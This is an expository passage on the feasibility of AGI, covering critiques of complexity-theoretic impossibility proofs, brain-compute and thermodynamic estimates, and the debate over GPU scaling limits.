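Guerzhoy tests the argument on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The proof uses no facts about people, so "image recognition in ImageNet" could replace "AGI" throughout. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. Even if that problem really is intractable and the engineers were lucky, the same proof would apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness, which is obviously easy to learn.

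The theorem therefore does not set a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, although van Rooij and colleagues believed it did. They made Ingenia's task easier in several ways but also made it harder by requiring her method to work for every distribution. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, had already found that implicit assumptions limit how far some of them apply.

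One possible defence is that D is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate samples from it. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij treats this restriction as significant. But it still allows distributions in which people mostly utter gibberish, and ones in which the "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that nobody knows how to reverse. In a later article, van Rooij and Guest still say psychologists should realize that AI systems are decoys and that they cannot scale.

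### Why the distribution is hard to narrow

Repairing the proof would require replacing the arbitrary distribution with the human one, which nobody has described mathematically. The human distribution clearly has a lot of structure. For example, human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow a grammar. Such structure allows a learner with suitable built-in assumptions to succeed, even though the no-free-lunch theorem rules out success on average. Convolutional networks, which are built on the assumption that the same small patterns can appear anywhere in an image, learned ImageNet partly because photographs fit that assumption.

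Guerzhoy also considers repairing the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, including encryption. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key as long as the message, no learner can predict the result. But no other person could predict it either, so this is hardly a failure of human-like intelligence. If the data include the person's working, or a textbook that explains the algorithm, learning may become easy. A successful repair would need a kind of behaviour that people can learn from examples but machines provably cannot.

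Children are a problem for any such repair, because they learn to behave like people within about twenty years, from a limited number of examples. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then at least one computational learner can cope with the actual human distribution. Children start with a brain that evolution has prepared for the task, and engineers might not find an equally good starting point, but the Ingenia theorem gives no reason to think they can't.

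### The limit on program length

A less obvious weakness of the theorem is that the problem's difficulty comes from the limit K. In the instances that Hirahara proved hard, y depends only on whether the number of 1s in certain positions of x is odd or even. Finding those positions is easy. Suppose x has three bits, y = 1 means odd, and the examples are 100, 110 and 011, all with y = 1. The first example shows that position 1 counts. The second then shows that position 2 doesn't, and the third that position 3 does. Computers solve much larger puzzles like this quickly by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations.

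It is NP-hard to decide whether a much shorter program could replace the plain list of positions. An engineer with enough memory for the list could predict y perfectly without answering that question. Van Rooij and colleagues note that Ingenia can always buy more memory and face the problem again with a larger K, but in these instances the extra memory would make her task easy.

Nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard when length isn't tightly limited, and Hirahara describes serious obstacles to proving it. Computer scientists can show that learning is intractable in this case by assuming that secure cryptography exists, but this is a stronger assumption, and the proofs still concern artificial distributions.

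### Worst cases and typical cases

Neural networks are a well-known example of why such results should not be applied too directly. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with any number of inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs one of two values, depending on whether the total passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds makes the network classify a given set of examples correctly.

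Engineers still train networks with billions of weights every day. This doesn't contradict the proof, because they don't need a perfect fit to every possible set of examples, and they can use a larger network than the task requires. Blum and Rivest themselves described a case in which switching to a more powerful network makes training easy.

The exam timetable shows how much the choice of instances matters. Suppose a program places the exams one at a time and goes back whenever it gets stuck. In the worst case, its running time can grow exponentially with the number of exams. But the mathematician Herbert Wilf showed in 1984 that if a coin toss decides whether each pair of exams clashes, the program considers an average of only about 197 partial timetables, whether there are a hundred exams or a million. Four exams that all clash with one another can't fit into three slots, and a hundred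 exams contain about 61,000 such groups on average, so the program soon runs into one and correctly answers that no timetable exists.

Real clashes don't come from coin tosses, and other kinds of instance behave differently. Random instances become much harder when there are so many clashes that a timetable may only just be possible. With only two slots, every instance is easy, because placing one exam forces all the exams that clash with it into the other slot, and so on. So knowing that timetabling is NP-complete isn't enough to tell whether a particular school will have trouble. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues proved that some distributions are hard to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them. Guerzhoy adds that nobody has proved that it isn't.

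### Complexity results of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not overturned the assumption that NP contains problems outside BPP. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes it as widely believed but unproven. Proving it would not fix the flaw in the Ingenia argument.

Guerzhoy also suggests that P ≠ NP may be a questionable premise. If producing creatures with human language were intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and he finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. But a simpler explanation, based on his own criticism of the Ingenia theorem, is that the particular problem evolution solved may not have been one of the hard cases.

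The more relevant recent results concern how hard problems are on typical inputs. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that problems about data are average-case by nature, which makes it hard to base their difficulty on worst-case assumptions. Nobody has shown that NP is hard on average if it is hard in the worst case. According to Hirahara, if NP is easy on average, then efficient learning is possible for a broad class of distributions that fast programs can sample. Hirahara and Nanashima showed in 2025 that an efficient form of inductive inference would also be possible under that assumption. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (2026), they proved that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard, on average, to estimate the length of the shortest program that fits imperfect data reasonably well.

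So even if the assumption behind the Ingenia theorem is true, an engineer with enough memory might still be able to learn efficiently from a very wide range of data. A proof that rules this out would need to assume at least that NP is hard on average.

### What a sound proof would need

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people. Encryption protects bank transfers because typical keys are hard to break, not just the hardest ones. A result showing that learning from people is also hard in typical cases would be a serious obstacle to AGI.

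A proof that learning human-like thought from data is intractable would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough for mathematics and in a way psychologists could check against real people. It would then have to show that this behaviour is hard to learn in typical situations, even for a learner with helpful built-in assumptions and plenty of memory, and explain why children still manage to learn it.

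The proof would also need actual numbers. Exponential growth is no obstacle if learning is still feasible for the longest situations people deal with, so someone would have to calculate the length at which it stops being feasible. Finally, a machine can be generally intelligent without behaving like a person, and engineers can train it by trial and error on tasks where a program checks the answers. A proof about learning from human examples would not apply to that kind of training.

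## The human brain as a yardstick for energy and computing power

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops use, so general intelligence is possible at that power, at least in living tissue. Engineers who want to match this in silicon need to know how much computing the brain does and how much energy a chip would use to do the same amount. A chip's energy use is easy to measure, but serious estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten million.

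The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Brains don't do arithmetic this way, so researchers estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. A builder can work out how many bricks would replace the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. Such an estimate therefore shows how much computing is enough, which may be more than is necessary. It also leaves out training, which usually takes far more computing than running the finished system.

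### Counting synapses

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and multiplied three rough figures:

- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses
- 0.1 to 1 spike per second through each synapse
- 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike

Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. One FLOP is enough to add the spike's effect to the receiving neuron's total, and 100 leaves room for more complicated synapses and for learning. The estimate also has to cover the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. Common models of a neuron need between 100 and a million FLOP per second, so the brain's 10^11 or so neurons give the same range again. Carlsmith thought that the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical messengers and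 the activity of cells other than neurons, would add little.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Counting by spikes is valid only if a silent synapse needs no computation. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, the total would be at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second. Neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would require about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Most of the difficulty came from a single type of receptor, and without it a much smaller network was enough. Carlsmith found the result interesting but not decisive. A system that takes a supercomputer to predict, as a hurricane may, can't necessarily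 do everything the supercomputer can.

Counting parts can also greatly overestimate computing power. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, but it performs about 10^14. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way if groups of neurons work together to represent a single quantity.

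### Comparing a known circuit with a program

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job we partly understand. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, which processes images before they travel down the optic nerve. In his experience, a robot needed about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement in one patch of an image. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each for one patch, and people can't tell separate images apart at more than about ten a second. The retina therefore does the equivalent of 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations a second. Moravec scaled this up by weight to get roughly 10^14 for the whole brain.

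However, besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different light levels and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. The rest of the brain may also need more or less computing per gram than the retina. Carlsmith gave this method less weight than counting synapses, though he took similar estimates for the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range wasn't much too low.

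He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at less than 10 per cent.

### Two revisions in opposite directions

Byrnes (2023) lowered the estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He preferred the lower synapse count and thought one FLOP per spike was enough. He then removed roughly another factor of 100, because engineers who understood the brain's methods could program them directly instead of simulating neurons. He admitted he had no justification for that particular number, but later added an encouraging example. A perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo, a games console with a 3-megahertz processor, needed a 3-gigahertz PC, but less exact emulators had run most of the same games on 25-megahertz machines.

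Byrnes called 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound, and gave a 75 per cent chance that a single 2023 gaming PC could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The PC would also need enough memory. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, but raised the estimate to 100 after a reader reminded him of people who can memorize thousands of books.

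Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, raised the estimate to between 10^20 and 10^21. They argued that a synapse would not need its hundreds of proteins if a single number could represent it. Citing Beniaguev's network, they added three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for the complexity of neurons. They added two more because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and also computes when it does not fire. They placed the result near the top of Carlsmith's range, which they gave as 10^15 to 10^21, but the main range in his report ends at 10^17.

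### The Landauer limit

The brain's energy use provides a check on these figures. Suppose a box contains a single gas molecule, which represents 0 if it is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. To erase the bit, someone has to make it 0 whatever it was before, for example by pushing the molecule into the left half with a piston. At volume v and absolute temperature T, the molecule's pressure is kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. If the box has volume V, the work needed to halve it slowly is

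∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

This energy ends up as heat in the surroundings. No device can avoid releasing it, because erasing a bit turns two possible states into one and so lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits, and 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

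A FLOP and a bit erasure are different units, so 7 × 10^21 erasures per second does not mean 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers turns 32 bits into 16. If a circuit discards the inputs, it loses about 16 bits, which releases at least 5 × 10^-20 joules of heat. If it keeps them, it might avoid releasing that heat. Rolf Landauer showed that only operations that lose information have to release heat, and Charles Bennett later showed how to do any computation without losing information. But real machines make errors, and Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that correcting errors means erasing bits, so a noisy machine has to keep using energy as a computation gets longer.

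The limit also gives no direct measure of how much the brain computes. Byrnes notes that a long nerve fibre uses energy in proportion to its length just to carry a spike. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, enough, at the limit, to erase more than ten billion bits, and he doubts that the brain does anything like that much unavoidable computing per spike.

This makes the highest estimates look doubtful. At 10^21 FLOP per second, the brain would have only 2 × 10^-20 joules per operation, less than the minimum for a 16-bit multiplication that discards its inputs. At 10^20, it would use only about four times that minimum, even though its spikes are extremely wasteful by this standard. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that they are counting the operations a computer would need to imitate the brain, but that count would measure how hard neurons are to simulate, as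 in the hurricane example, and would not show that the brain computes so efficiently.

### How far chips are from the limits

An AI chip uses far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling and other equipment and does about 10^15 useful FLOP per second. That is 1.4 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP, about 30 million times the minimum for a multiplication that discards its inputs. Nvidia's specifications imply that its next generation, Blackwell, uses a little over half as much energy per operation.

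If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP and is about 70 times as efficient as the H100. At 10^17 FLOP per second, it would be 7,000 times as efficient, but at 10^13, the H100 would be slightly more efficient than the brain.

Chips use so much energy partly because a FLOP takes thousands of smaller operations, and partly because moving data to and from memory takes energy. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a single logical operation in a modern transistor releases about 10^-16 joules, roughly 35,000 times the Landauer limit. Lowering the voltage would help, but only to a point. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 0.06 volts for every tenfold change in current, so it needs at least 0.24 volts to pass 10,000 times as much current when on as when off. Since the energy grows with the square of the voltage, going from 1 volt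 to 0.24 would save only a factor of about 17. Some experimental designs can get below the 0.06-volt minimum.

Quantum theory also limits computing speed, but the limits are so high that engineers can ignore them. Hans Bremermann calculated in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits a second. Seth Lloyd obtained a similar figure in 2000, about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, from a theorem that a system with energy E can perform at most 2Et/πħ operations in time t, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. To reach that speed, a computer would have to devote the energy of its entire mass to computing. At ordinary speeds, the energy required is tiny. Flipping a bit in a billionth of a second requires about 1.7 × 10^-25 joules to be available, far less than the heat released by erasing the bit.

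### Intelligence per joule

FLOP per joule is a poor measure of how much a system learns or achieves with its energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures that come closer. The first is how many new bits of information about the structure of its environment a system stores per joule. The second is how many bits of control it has per joule. A system that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes, for example, has three bits of control.

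They warn that such numbers are comparable only if the task, the time allowed, the precision and the way energy is counted are the same. In one of their examples, a system receives a blank memory from outside and copies information into it while releasing almost no heat. The system appears to beat the Landauer limit because the energy needed to blank the memory was used elsewhere.

Takahashi and Hayashi also compare two language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same text. The larger one took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 joules more to train and could compress a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of test text by a further 4.5 × 10^8 bits. That is a gain of about 0.1 bits per joule, against a theoretical limit of 3.5 × 10^20. But the result depends on the amount of test text, and would double with two billion tokens. They attribute the diminishing returns from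 larger models to algorithms and engineering losses, not to thermodynamics.

The same warning applies to comparisons between a 20-watt brain and a data centre. The 20-watt figure excludes the years of learning and the rest of the body, which brings the total to about 100 watts. Over 20 years, the brain alone uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly 370 times as much. But a company can copy a trained model at almost no cost, while each person has to grow up separately, so their relative efficiency depends on how many copies the training energy is divided among.

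### The five missing orders of magnitude

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used their estimate of the brain's computing power to forecast the price of AGI. They accepted that AGI is possible and asked whether it would do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less by 2043. At 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, an AGI would need between 100,000 and a million H100s. At an optimistic $2.50 an hour per chip, it would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so the price would have to fall by about five orders of magnitude to reach $25.

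They expected better hardware to provide one or two of these. Computing per dollar had been improving by about 27 per cent a year, a rate that would make computing some 38 times cheaper in 15 years. The rest would have to come from an AGI that needed far less computing than their estimate for the brain. They estimated a 16 per cent chance that the two together would be enough.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also describe the gap in energy efficiency as about five orders of magnitude, but by their own figures it is larger. A million H100s would draw 1.4 gigawatts, 70 million times as much as a brain. The price has to fall by a smaller factor because employers pay people much more than it costs to power their brains. At the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour that they assume, the brain's 20 watts would cost about a seventh of a cent an hour.

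Everything depends on the estimate of the brain, as the table shows. It uses their figures for the H100 throughout.

| FLOP per second | Whose estimate? | H100s needed | Power | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Byrnes, upper bound | 0.1 | 140 watts | $0.25 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts | $2.50 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, top of main range | 100 | 140 kilowatts | $250 |
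| 10^21 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, upper figure | 1 million | 1.4 gigawatts | $2.5 million |

Their hardware forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. The lowest cloud price they found for an H100 in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour. By early 2026, typical prices were around $2 to $3, close to the $2.50 they had assumed.

How much computing useful AI needs is a separate question from how much the brain does. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, uses 32 billion parameters for each token, at about two FLOP per parameter. At 50 tokens a second, it needs only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, cost $25 per million output tokens. An hour of continuous writing at the same speed would cost $4.50. The text the model reads is charged separately and can be the larger part of the bill in long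 jobs.

Neither model can do everything a person can, so these prices don't prove that AGI will cost less than $25 an hour. That is what an AGI needing 10^16 FLOP per second would have cost in 2023, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's prices. They spread their probabilities for the computing required evenly over the powers of ten from 10^16 or less up to 10^25 or more, but models that do a good deal of skilled work with far less than 10^16 are strong evidence that the lower end deserves more weight. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had concluded that if AGI became cheap by 2043, it would almost certainly be because it needed much less computing than a brain.

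### Copying the wiring

Engineers could also try to copy the brain through whole-brain emulation, which would mean mapping every neuron and synapse and simulating them all on a computer. In principle, this requires good enough models of the parts but no theory of intelligence.

Attempts to simulate a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, have been discouraging. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of computing power was not the main obstacle.

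Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, activity spread to the ones that extend the fly's mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the simulation's predictions. So researchers can learn a good deal about a simple reflex from a wiring map. But the map doesn't show how synapses change with learning, or how chemical signals alter the whole circuit when the fly is hungry or asleep.

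The MICrONS project addressed part of this problem in mice. In 2025 it published a map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with over 500 million synapses, and recordings of about 75,000 neurons made while the mouse watched videos. The data took up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of the mapped tissue, so a map with the same detail would take up roughly 2 × 10^21 bytes and would still lack most of the information about how the synapses behave.

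Better data alone may not tell researchers which details of the brain an emulation can leave out. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and change everything. They found interesting patterns, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information. An emulation that keeps every detail to be safe might need as much computing power as the highest estimates for the brain.

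### Chips that work like neurons

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's hardware rather than a particular brain. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and most compute mainly when a spike arrives, so inactive parts use little energy. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, has up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts.

The system would need about 200 kilowatts if it were scaled up to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. If it were scaled up to 10^14 synapses, it would need about 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much as a brain. Future chips will probably do better, and spiking hardware can already save energy on tasks where little happens most of the time. But copying the brain's style of computing doesn't automatically make a chip as efficient as a brain. Spiking chips also need suitable training methods and software,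 whereas developers have spent years adapting today's AI models to ordinary chips.

More exotic replacements for the transistor will take longer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list improvements to transistors that took 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production. They estimate a less than 1 per cent chance that a superior technology will be available on a large scale by 2043.

### Whether AGI can exist and how many we could run

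The limits of Landauer, Bremermann and Lloyd apply to brains too, so they don't rule out AGI. The energy use of present chips doesn't rule it out either. Even if an AGI needed 10^21 FLOP per second, it would use 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It would be extremely expensive, but people could build it.

Energy matters much more for how many AGIs people could run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that a hundred million of them at about a gigawatt each would use 10^17 watts, comparable to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable. The same number running on H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each would need about 140 gigawatts, less than a third of average US electricity use.

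## Tim Dettmers's forecast that hardware limits will stop progress

Physics allows chips far more efficient than today's, but engineers may run out of affordable improvements long before they reach the Landauer limit. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks they already have with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he predicted that AI scaling could continue for only one or perhaps two more years.

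Dettmers knows the hardware well. He built his reputation on quantization, which stores each of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in fewer bits. Dettmers (2026) says in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips implement his findings.

Dettmers's definition of AGI is unusually demanding because it requires a machine to do everything people can do, including physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. A machine does not need a body to match the median human on most cognitive tasks, so his arguments about chips and robots need to be tested separately.

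### From slow memory to the end of scaling

In outline, the argument about chips is:

1. A computer has to bring data together before it can compute with them. Smaller transistors make the computing much cheaper, but they do far less for the cost of moving data.
2. GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once.
3. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers could pay for this with roughly steady budgets, but now the budgets themselves have to grow exponentially.
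4. Better software can't make up the difference, because the transformer is already close to the physical optimum and most new ideas only refine old ones.
5. Scaling will therefore soon become physically infeasible, and AGI will not happen.

Dettmers illustrates the first step with a processor's caches, the small memories next to its computing circuits. All cache levels use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data have further to travel. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP per second, but its memory could not supply data fast enough, so most of that speed would be useless.

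His one-off features are 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small matrices), high-bandwidth memory, a unit for faster transfers within the chip, and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. The reductions in precision show why he calls them one-off. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 halves the data each time, but engineers can't keep halving the number of bits for long. They can still connect chips better within racks and data centres, though he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

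In the third step, Dettmers generalizes from many fields that each further gain takes exponentially more resources. Particle physics experiments, for example, cost billions of dollars and have mostly ruled out theories without revealing what dark matter is. He applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, so he expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do instead of starting a runaway process.

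### Why a fast chip spends most of its time waiting

The memory bottleneck is easiest to see when a language model writes text. The model produces one token at a time, and in the simplest designs the chip has to read every weight from memory for each token. Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second between the memory and the computing circuits.

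A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights occupies 70 gigabytes. At 3,350 gigabytes per second, the chip takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights once. It does the arithmetic, about two operations per weight or 140 billion in all, in about 0.07 milliseconds. With one user, the arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and a chip with ten times as many circuits would write no faster.

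The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but its higher memory bandwidth, 4.8 terabytes a second, cuts the time per token to about 15 milliseconds. Storing the weights in 4 bits would cut the H100's time to about 10 milliseconds.

The operator can also serve many users at once, since the chip can use each weight for all of them after reading it once. With about 300 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. But the chip also has to store and read intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for every conversation. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, this cache takes up about 1.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens, even at 8 bits. The H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for six such conversations.

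Eight H100s that share one copy of the model could hold about 350. Reading everything would then take about 24 milliseconds per token, and the arithmetic would take about 4 milliseconds. This is much better, but the arithmetic circuits are still idle most of the time. Dettmers thinks large companies have had an advantage in running large models because only a service with many users can fill so many places.

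### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered within days in an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". He also leads the kernel team at Together AI, a company that rents out computing for AI. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that systems running finished models often use less than 10 per cent. Fu expects the next tenfold gain in performance to come from better software designed together with the hardware.

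He also argues that models lag behind hardware. Developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips and had hardly begun to use clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones. So even if chips had stopped improving that December, the next models would still have benefited from the improvements already made.

Both points are right, but neither allows endless growth. Training that uses 20 per cent of the chips' capacity can become at most five times as efficient on the same chips. The low figure for running models is partly caused by Dettmers's bottleneck, since the idle circuits in the example above are waiting for data. Programmers can reduce the waiting by storing less and arranging the work better, but they can't simply put the other 90 per cent to use.

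Dettmers and Fu disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. When they appeared together on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, both thought that AI agents were already useful for demanding work. Fu had found them useful for writing GPU kernels, which he considered one of the hardest tests for them.

### What a scaling law says about cost

Dettmers accepts scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a DeepMind model called Chinchilla:

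L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error when it predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to over 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the reducible error, which shrinks as the model and its data grow.

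Halving the second term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the third takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as much data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving both terms multiplies it by 7.7 × 11.9, or about 90. A second halving multiplies it by 90 again. The factor depends on the fit, and a 2024 reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues implies about 50.

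Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a predicted error of 1.94, or 0.25 above the minimum. Halving this reducible error would take about 540 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. By the same formula, Fu's tenfold gain would cut it by about 30 per cent.

This illustrates Dettmers's third step. In data up to 2023, the research group Epoch AI found that the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could afford 90 times the compute after about 14 years. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the same increase would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to $9 billion, and the next halving would cost over $800 billion.

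But a small reduction in error can make a large difference to what a system can do. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 2 per cent of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. If the rate falls to 1 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Every further halving doubles the length again, so steady progress on one measure can be exponential progress on another. "Linear progress needs exponential resources" is a fair description of the Chinchilla formula, but we can't infer from it how useful the progress will be.

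### Chips, electricity, text and money

Even if chips keep improving, developers could run short of chips or of something else. *What if we run out of capacity* collects statements by executives, including Sam Altman's in February 2025 that OpenAI was out of GPUs. A year later, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expected "no relief until 2028". A chip shortage slows growth, but it also shows that customers want more chips than factories can make.

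Electricity may be harder to expand. In October 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said the company might have chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates that Anthropic's computing drew at least 1 gigawatt at the end of 2025 and will draw about 3 at the end of 2026 and 10 a year later. If Anthropic kept tripling its use each year, it alone would need about 270 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than half of average US electricity use. Growth at this pace therefore has to slow within a few years, whatever happens to chip design.

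The supply of human-written text is also limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run out of Data?* (2024) that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. By the Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible error twice raises the data needed from 1.4 trillion tokens to about 200 trillion. Halving it a third time would take over 2,000 trillion, several times the estimated supply.

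Developers can reuse text a few times with little loss, and they can generate new training data. To train coding agents, Dettmers and his colleagues picked random functions from working software and told a model to fix a bug that did not exist. The model found other things to improve. They turned each change into a problem description, had the model solve it, and kept the solution if it overlapped enough with the original change. A thousand functions could provide a large amount of training material, and the project began with 32 GPUs. A shortage of text therefore limits one way to train models, though generated data work best in fields like programming, where plausible tasks are easy to produce.

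Money is the least physical of the four limits and may be the first to matter. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects total investment in AI infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and discusses whether so much borrowing could cause a debt crisis. Investors can stop paying at any time, and if they did, progress that depends on ever larger budgets would slow abruptly.

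### Have GPUs stopped improving?

The claim that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018 is wrong for arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured trends from the mid-2000s to 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the price of a chip doubled about every five years, so the amount of 16-bit arithmetic a dollar bought doubled roughly every two years.

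The claim is much closer to the truth for moving data. Memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, and bandwidth per dollar only about once a decade. Two chips show the same pattern after 2017. The H100 of 2022 performs about eight times as many 16-bit operations a second as the V100 of 2017 and has 3.7 times its bandwidth, but it cost roughly three times as much. Buyers therefore got over two and a half times as much arithmetic per dollar, but only slightly more bandwidth.

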